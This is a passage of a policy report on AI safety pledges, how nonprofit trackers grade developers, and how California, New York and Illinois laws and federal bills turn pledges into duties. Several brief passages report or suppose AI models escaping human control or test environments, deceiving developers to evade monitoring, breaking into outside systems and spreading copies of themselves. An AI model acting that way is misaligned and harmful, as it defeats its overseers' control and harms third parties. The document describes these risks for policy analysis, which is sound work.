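| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies, on 37 indicators | July 2026 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |
| SaferAI | The text of twelve frameworks, on 65 criteria | July 2026 | In the 2025 paper: Anthropic 34%; OpenAI 33%; median 18%; Cohere 8% |
| Seoul Tracker | Whether Seoul signatories published frameworks, and how good they were | Report of February 2025 | No company above B-; six F grades |
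| AI Lab Watch | A broad range of safety practices | September 2025 | Google DeepMind 20%; Meta 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence on the White House promises from 16 companies, on 30 indicators | One study, with evidence to December 2024 | OpenAI 83%; average 53%; Apple 13% |

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgment. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade the companies in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey. Companies get credit for answering because it is one of the indicators.

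SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has a stricter rubric. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier edition of the rubric with the same number of criteria. At SaferAI, Stelling and her co-authors took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

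A company that copied the best provision any rival had adopted on each criterion would have scored 51%, nearly three times the median, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. On measuring risk and setting limits, however, the same company would have scored just 28%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do that part well.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, created the Seoul Tracker. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, published in Journal of Cyber Policy, reported the tracker's first results. The tracker's author called the grades one opinionated view and asked readers not to take them too seriously.

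Wang and colleagues turned the wording of the eight White House promises into thirty yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. That is moderate agreement, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague promises. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their safety teams, but the text doesn't say what a team must be able to do to count as empowered.

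Some of the study's high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and passed automatically.

Trackers that use different methods can rank the same companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch put DeepMind far ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI reads only the companies' frameworks, and Meta's contained firmer commitments than DeepMind's. Other trackers also count factors such as published safety research. These differences in method are reasonable, but they let a company quote whichever tracker rates it highest.

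The scores also don't distinguish companies that broke a promise from those that never made one, so an investor can't use them to tell whether a company keeps its word. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework, and DeepSeek never signed, yet both received an F for safety frameworks in the 2026 index. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't, both received a D-.

Trackers can also disappear. One man, Zach Stein-Perlman, ran both AI Lab Watch and a sister site that examined companies' safety claims, and as of July 2026 he had updated neither since September 2025. The Future of Life Institute is more financially secure because Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021. Unlike the accountants' Public Oversight Board, it doesn't need dues from the industry it grades. SaferAI is less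 independent of one company it rates. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati firm that came third in its ratings.

### What trackers can see

Trackers are good at noticing missing documents, late reports and changes in wording. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results, so anyone could see that it had broken its promise to share those results. xAI published the card the following month. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that the final version of xAI's framework left out specific limits on dangerous capabilities that had been in a draft. Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above the draft's limits.

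Security is much harder to judge. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of the sixteen companies zero for protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. But a zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. A company might have excellent security and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The Future of Life Institute doesn't score how much companies spend on securing weights, because they rarely disclose it.

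Trackers also have to take companies' word for what happened in their tests. The institute says that it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with careful staff and a thin framework may score worse than one with a detailed framework that nobody follows. Buyers would soon have complained about a merchant who wrote fine letters and sent bad cloth, but a skipped safety test may have no visible consequence for years, or ever.

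Outside testers could fill part of this gap, but the 2026 index found weaknesses in outside testing too. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Only OpenAI said how external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. No company had run a controlled trial of how much the models in the index help people cause harm.

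Trackers can therefore easily establish whether a company published a document on time. They know less about the more important question of whether the document serves its purpose, which is to make the company act differently when a model turns out to be dangerous.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most demanding promise in any framework was to pause development. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the old Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

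In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this commitment. Reviewers for the 2026 index described what remained as "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. They also credited the new framework for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures.

Competition was the main reason for the change. If Anthropic stopped for six months and its rivals did not, a less careful company might produce a dangerous model at about the same time. Anthropic would have given up money and influence without making anyone safer. A promise to stop made more sense while the company could hope that its rivals would copy it or that governments would make everyone stop.

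Anthropic's review of its old policy was mixed, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had led the company to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. Legislators in California and New York later put the idea into law. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had moved slowly.

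An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee expected some people to be upset, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Thezvi replied that Anthropic was now "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release models based on arguments it found reasonable. He added that the company had previously changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. One of the index's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

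In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a copy of the employee's post on another forum, readers disagreed about what had been promised. An earlier essay about such commitments had said that a developer would delay a model "if needed" until safeguards were in place. One commenter thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying", but acknowledged that the essay also raised the concern that responsible companies would be bound by rules that others ignored. A disputed breach is unlikely to lead to much of a boycott, as with the weaver's cloth.

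The defence is right that a company may revise a policy it has always described as open to revision. But the competition Anthropic faced in 2026 was foreseeable, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic's promise as a firm commitment learned that it described what the company intended to do under conditions that had not lasted.

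### What the rewrite cost

Evidence of a penalty is hard to find. Anthropic had no public share price in February 2026, so nobody can repeat the test Armour and colleagues ran on fined companies. If some customers or job applicants stayed away, the effect would be difficult to separate from everything else that happened to the fast-growing company that year.

Despite the change, Anthropic's overall grade in July 2026 was still a C+, the same as in the institute's previous index in winter 2025, and it again came first. It also had the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-. The institute urged it to reverse the decision, but the index compares companies across 37 indicators, and Anthropic was still more open than its rivals on most of them.

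One reason is that, according to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. A customer who left Anthropic to punish it would have found much the same policy at another leading American developer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these retreats to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

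Promises that depend on competitors are also fragile. If four developers each promise to pause only if the other three would, and one drops out, the others are released without having broken their promises. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But each offer required companies in several countries to stop together on terms they could verify. None of the offers specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

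In the same year, Anthropic lost an important customer, the American defence department, which had demanded unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. A government could in principle act for the public by refusing to buy from developers that break their safety pledges, but in this case it stopped buying from a developer that kept a restriction.

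### Whether exposure changes conduct

A failing grade did not keep xAI out of the White House Accord. In the 2026 index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, received an F, and for the first time did not answer the institute's survey. Less than three months later, Elon Musk signed the Accord for xAI, alongside the heads of companies with much better grades.

There are some signs that exposure works. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and testing its models more thoroughly. Twelve companies published frameworks after Seoul, where they had accepted a deadline that anyone could check. The common explanation is that companies care about their reputation with regulators and recruits, and Stelling and colleagues cite research that supports this.

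But legal deadlines may explain much of this. The institute noted that Meta, xAI and the three leaders had published or updated fuller frameworks when European and American rules were about to apply to them. A company that expects the law to require a framework has good reason to write one early, whatever grade a nonprofit gives it. Improvement by companies that no such law covers would be stronger evidence that the grades matter. The four companies without frameworks in the 2026 index mostly did badly, although the European Union's rules do apply to one of them, Mistral.

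Scores may also work indirectly. Wang and colleagues describe a study of an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. The researcher interviewed companies and campaigners and found that the scores gave social movements simple, newsworthy facts to use. On this view, a tracker can work even if its readers can't stop buying from a company, as long as some of them can organise a campaign or draft a bill.

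The clearest case of exposure changing a developer's conduct came from journalists' reporting on how OpenAI treated its staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised within days. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and released most former employees from the agreements.

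This mattered for safety because former employees are among the few people who know what happened inside a developer and can talk about it. But the conditions for reputational pressure were unusually favourable. Reporters had the documents, nobody could dispute their contents, and OpenAI needed to keep hiring engineers who could easily work for a rival. Even then, publicity doesn't reliably work. Two years later, the institute's reviewers marked Meta down for actively enforcing its own non-disparagement agreement.

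## Laws and bills that turn AI pledges into duties, 2025 to 2026

Embarrassing publicity led OpenAI to release former employees from promises never to criticise it. Since 1 January 2026, California law has forbidden frontier developers to use contracts that stop risk staff from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed close copies of the law, and the European Union has rules that overlap with all three. But developers still write much of what these laws enforce.

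### From a veto to three similar laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, went further. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would also have imposed duties on companies that rented out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

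The next bill, SB 53, followed that report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, but the legislature then replaced its text with one close to California's, removing the ban.

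Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He told reporters that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the largest developers do business in all three states and are unlikely to run a different safety programme for each.

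*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

### A promise the developer writes and the state enforces

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. As of May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the computing threshold in estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The true number is probably higher, since developers often don't reveal how much computing they used.

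A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

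The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds when one is, and how it protects unreleased model weights. But the legislature left the developer to decide how dangerous is too dangerous and which safeguards are enough.

Suppose a developer says in its framework that it will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer had skipped a test in 2024, a tracker could at most have publicised the fact. Now the attorney general can sue the developer for departing from its framework. Falsely claiming to have run the test may be a second violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

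If a rival writes that it will run such tests "where appropriate", it can skip one with little legal risk. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to break. Trackers create the opposite incentive. SaferAI, for example, gives less credit for things a company says it may consider. Lawsuits and grades are both weak tools alone, but together they penalise both broken promises and vague ones.

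A developer can also weaken its framework openly. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve the change. A company could delete a promise to pause, explain that its rivals had not made the same promise, and still comply with the law.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it dropped its commitment to pause from the voluntary policy.

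SB 53 is an unusual case of absorption because it gives legal force to a different set of rules for each developer. Parliament, by contrast, adopted one custom that merchants shared when it gave legal force to promissory notes in 1704.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same method and often the same words. The New York act requires slightly more, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

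| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 calculations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Models above 10^25 calculations, and others that the EU designates |
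| Duty to publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under the Code, though a summary can be enough |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories of the Code commit to it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the Code calls for outside testing, with exceptions |
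| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer must also alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for coverage, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. If skipping a test lets a developer release a model a month early, and that month is worth $10 million, a single fine won't deter it, even if discovery is certain. A court could find several violations, which could raise the total penalty, and a public judgment might scare off customers or recruits. But reputation tends to be a weak deterrent when the victims are third parties, as most victims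 of a catastrophic AI accident would be.

European fines could be much larger. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. According to CSIS, the AI Act sets only four broad duties for the most capable models: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with the details, after long consultation with companies and campaigners.

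A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign must show this some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The European rules are therefore closer to a hybrid regime with one common standard, whereas the American states enforce each company's own standard.

### Which promises became duties

Legislators took up only some of the promises that companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

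| Promise | What the three state laws require | What the developer still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Publish it, review it every year and justify changes | How strict it is |
| Test for dangerous capabilities, with outsiders' help | Describe the approach, follow it and summarise the results at release | Which tests to run, and whether outsiders take part |
| Keep risks below set limits, or not release the model | Follow any such rule in the framework | Whether to have such a rule |
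| Protect model weights | Describe security for unreleased weights and follow it | How much security is enough |
| Share information about risks | Report serious incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Whether to tell other companies |
| Report publicly on new models | Publish a report with each new model | How much detail to give beyond a short list |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Nothing | Everything |
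| Label AI-generated content, study risks to society, apply AI to climate change and cancer | Nothing, although other laws cover some labelling | Almost everything |

The promises that trackers found easiest to check, such as publishing a document by a deadline, mostly became firm duties. The promise to protect model weights, which trackers had the least information about, became a duty to follow a plan that the developer writes. The developer can redact parts of the plan to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

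The laws apply even to companies that made no pledges. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but it will need a framework if it crosses the computing and revenue thresholds and does business in one of these states. This solves a problem with voluntary pledges, which the least careful companies were free not to sign.

Developers must report only a narrow set of incidents. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the theft leads to harm on a catastrophic scale. The same applies when a developer loses control of a model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, provided this seriously increases the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers and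 did a few million dollars of damage.

### An early complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, which created the Seoul Tracker, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune reported that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

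The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it isn't clear that the complaint went any further. New York and Illinois could not have started a case in 2026 because their laws had not taken effect. The European Commission did not gain its powers to enforce these rules until August.

Two readers of OpenAI's framework disagreed about what it had promised, and outsiders had no agreed way to settle the question. The weaver and his buyer had the same trouble over what counted as good cloth. Under SB 53, a court could settle the question about the framework, but only if the attorney general brings a case. The Midas Project, customers and members of the public can't sue under the law. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits.

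Trackers, like any member of the public, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The California and Illinois laws also protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. These laws do not protect disclosures to journalists or trackers. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

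On balance, trackers have more information than before. They can read a report on each new model, compare successive frameworks and criticise the reasons given for each change. In Illinois, large developers must also provide their risk assessment summaries in machine-readable form. But incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use go to the state in confidence. California will publish only anonymous totals of the incidents, starting in January 2027, so a tracker may learn that three serious incidents occurred but not which developers had them.

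### How Illinois kept its audit

All three states considered requiring developers to pay outsiders to check them. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's bill contained this requirement, which met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but developers may report that they took no part.

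Illinois kept the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

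It is hard to say why Illinois succeeded where the others failed, and several factors may have contributed. The bill had broad support from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and another Illinois bill from the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also proposed audits. The eighteen months between signing and the first audits may have made the duty easier to accept. California and New York had already settled most of the other terms, so developers had less to dispute. Illinois legislators also voted after Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of its hacking abilities, which had alarmed even the White House.

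The law firm Cooley reasonably sees the Illinois Act as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework that covers the required subjects, follows that framework, and has published the required reports. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe. A developer that makes modest promises and keeps good records could therefore pass every year, much as an accounting firm could pass peer review by improving its paperwork.

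The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In 1941, when the SEC added a similar phrase to auditors' opinions, the accounting profession had a committee that could write the standards. AI auditors have no body with comparable authority, so the first auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what the phrase means.

Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in a lawsuit. That risk gives auditors some power over their clients. But Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, and the same risk gives them a reason to choose one who writes cautiously.

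### California's two laws on private checkers

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set conditions for those who check AI developers but do not require any developer to hire a checker.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", private groups with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating them, covering their expertise and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set up procedures to suspend or remove verifiers that lie in their applications, have conflicts of interest or do poor work. A verifier may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on its findings. Engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts will advise the agency in working groups.

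Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to use a verifier. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. The main reward for using a verifier is that if someone sues a developer for harm its model caused, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version would have given developers stronger protection, which might have persuaded more of them to take part but would have left victims worse off if a verifier was careless.

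The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports that it includes standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

The two laws could strengthen each other and the Illinois Act. Once California has a list of approved verifiers, a developer that needs an auditor in Illinois might choose from it, and a regulator might be suspicious of a developer that chose an auditor who wasn't on it. But most existing trackers would not fit easily into this system. SB 813 defines an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party and examines internal controls. The Future of Life Institute grades companies from public documents and surveys, with or without their consent. METR, which has inspected developers by agreement, seems a more likely candidate.

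### Why some developers backed the laws

AI companies split over SB 53. Anthropic supported it early, although Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that the company would have preferred a consistent federal law.

A careful developer has good reasons to want such a law. It already pays for testing and reports, so the law adds little to its costs but makes less careful rivals start paying too. The legislature wrote in its findings that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them gave the public enough information. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause showed how hard it is to keep a costly pledge when competitors haven't made it, and a law can remove that difficulty.

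Critics argue that if the law mostly requires what the leading companies already did, they may have supported it because it changed so little. A mild law can also prevent a stricter one. The credit industry backed Senator Proxmire's version of the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 when a tougher bill was before the House.

Companies influenced the laws. CSIS describes the frameworks, state bills and European Code as evolving together, with many of the same companies, academics and campaigners involved in each. But developers did not write SB 53 alone. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Copying existing practice was also a sensible start, because legislators knew that companies could comply.

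The industry's influence is easier to see in the provisions legislators removed, which were the ones most likely to make a developer act against its own judgment. Legislators in both California and New York dropped audit requirements, and those in New York also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The White House and the question of preemption

The Trump administration has opposed most state regulation of AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't override state laws by itself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a light-touch federal law that would override them.

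Overriding state laws in this way is called preemption, and its effect depends on whether the federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, they would still have to meet Illinois's 72-hour deadline under a floor, but could take 15 days everywhere under a ceiling. A ceiling could also end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

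Developers reasonably complain that fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow, though the three that exist are so similar that this is mostly a worry about the future. California and Illinois have also used preemption themselves, by barring their cities from regulating frontier models.

All three states let a developer report incidents under federal rules instead of state ones, once the state has recognised the federal rules as at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

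After Anthropic restricted Mythos, the administration briefly considered requiring a government review before the most capable models were released, but its June order only invited companies to give the government early access. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September was also voluntary.

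But the administration was willing to compel developers for other purposes. CSIS reports that on 12 June the administration used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It therefore seems to object more to standing safety rules, especially those set by states, than to telling developers what to do.

### Rival bills in Congress

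That summer AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside companies' systems, and the incidents gave the federal debate new urgency.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. The bill would require developers to report incidents, assess safety continuously and undergo independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

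By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

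Anthropic also circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the commerce department would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the most serious kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Unlike Arthur Andersen's reviewers, registered evaluators would have a duty to the public as well as to a paying client.

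The draft is more cautious about stopping a model than the original FRONTIER Act, which let the secretary act without first persuading a judge. Under the draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer from an official who panics or bears a grudge, but a hearing takes time, and a dangerous model may already be spreading copies of itself.

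Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If those laws included the Illinois audit requirement, one national system would replace the Illinois audits before they began. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how demanding the registered evaluators turn out to be.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. A Senate bill for an AI Safety Board was blocked.

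In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Data centres raise electricity bills and use land and water, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophic risks.

The result makes a federal ceiling on state laws less likely, but a strict federal law may not be close. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats will need Republican support for either. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and Michigan and Massachusetts already have frontier AI bills in progress.

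### Who should check the developers

These bills reflect a disagreement about the role of private checkers. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations signed a letter asking Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits and minimum federal standards that states could exceed.

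The Future of Life Institute was one of the signatories, so it evidently doesn't think its own index is enough. The signatories object to auditors measuring a company against promises the company wrote itself, not to private auditors in general.

Officials would find it hard to know what to require. SaferAI's scores suggest that even the best provisions in existing frameworks are weak on measuring risks and setting limits. A test written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028. An agency could revise its rules more easily than a legislature could, and it could start from existing standards, as the PCAOB did when it adopted the accounting profession's standards and replaced them over time.

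Supporters of licensing would let private evaluators keep doing the technical work but make them answer to the state. SB 813 and Anthropic's draft both take this approach, though only the draft would require developers to use the evaluators. A licensing agency can remove a dishonest evaluator, and evaluators can change their methods faster than legislators can change the law.

A licence doesn't make an evaluator independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an OpenAI incident in the summer. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as those involved in the incident. METR may have been impartial, but it could not easily have done the work if OpenAI had refused access.

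A $400,000 expense is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but it is serious for a nonprofit. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, and a similar levy could pay for evaluations. Developers would still bear the cost but would no longer decide which investigations to support.

The White House prefers to keep safety checks voluntary. A government laboratory and a willing developer can then start testing quickly, without first agreeing on a legal definition of catastrophe. Companies may also disclose more to a laboratory that cannot fine them. But the developers that most need checking, those with something to hide, can decline to take part.

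A licensed private auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, and voluntary testing can show a good deal about what a cooperative developer's model can do. Neither determines whether the framework is strict enough. That requires a standard set by someone other than the developer, and none of the three state laws assigns anyone to set one. When the first Illinois audit duties begin and California's criteria for verifiers are due in January 2028, auditors will still be checking most American developers against rules that the developers wrote.
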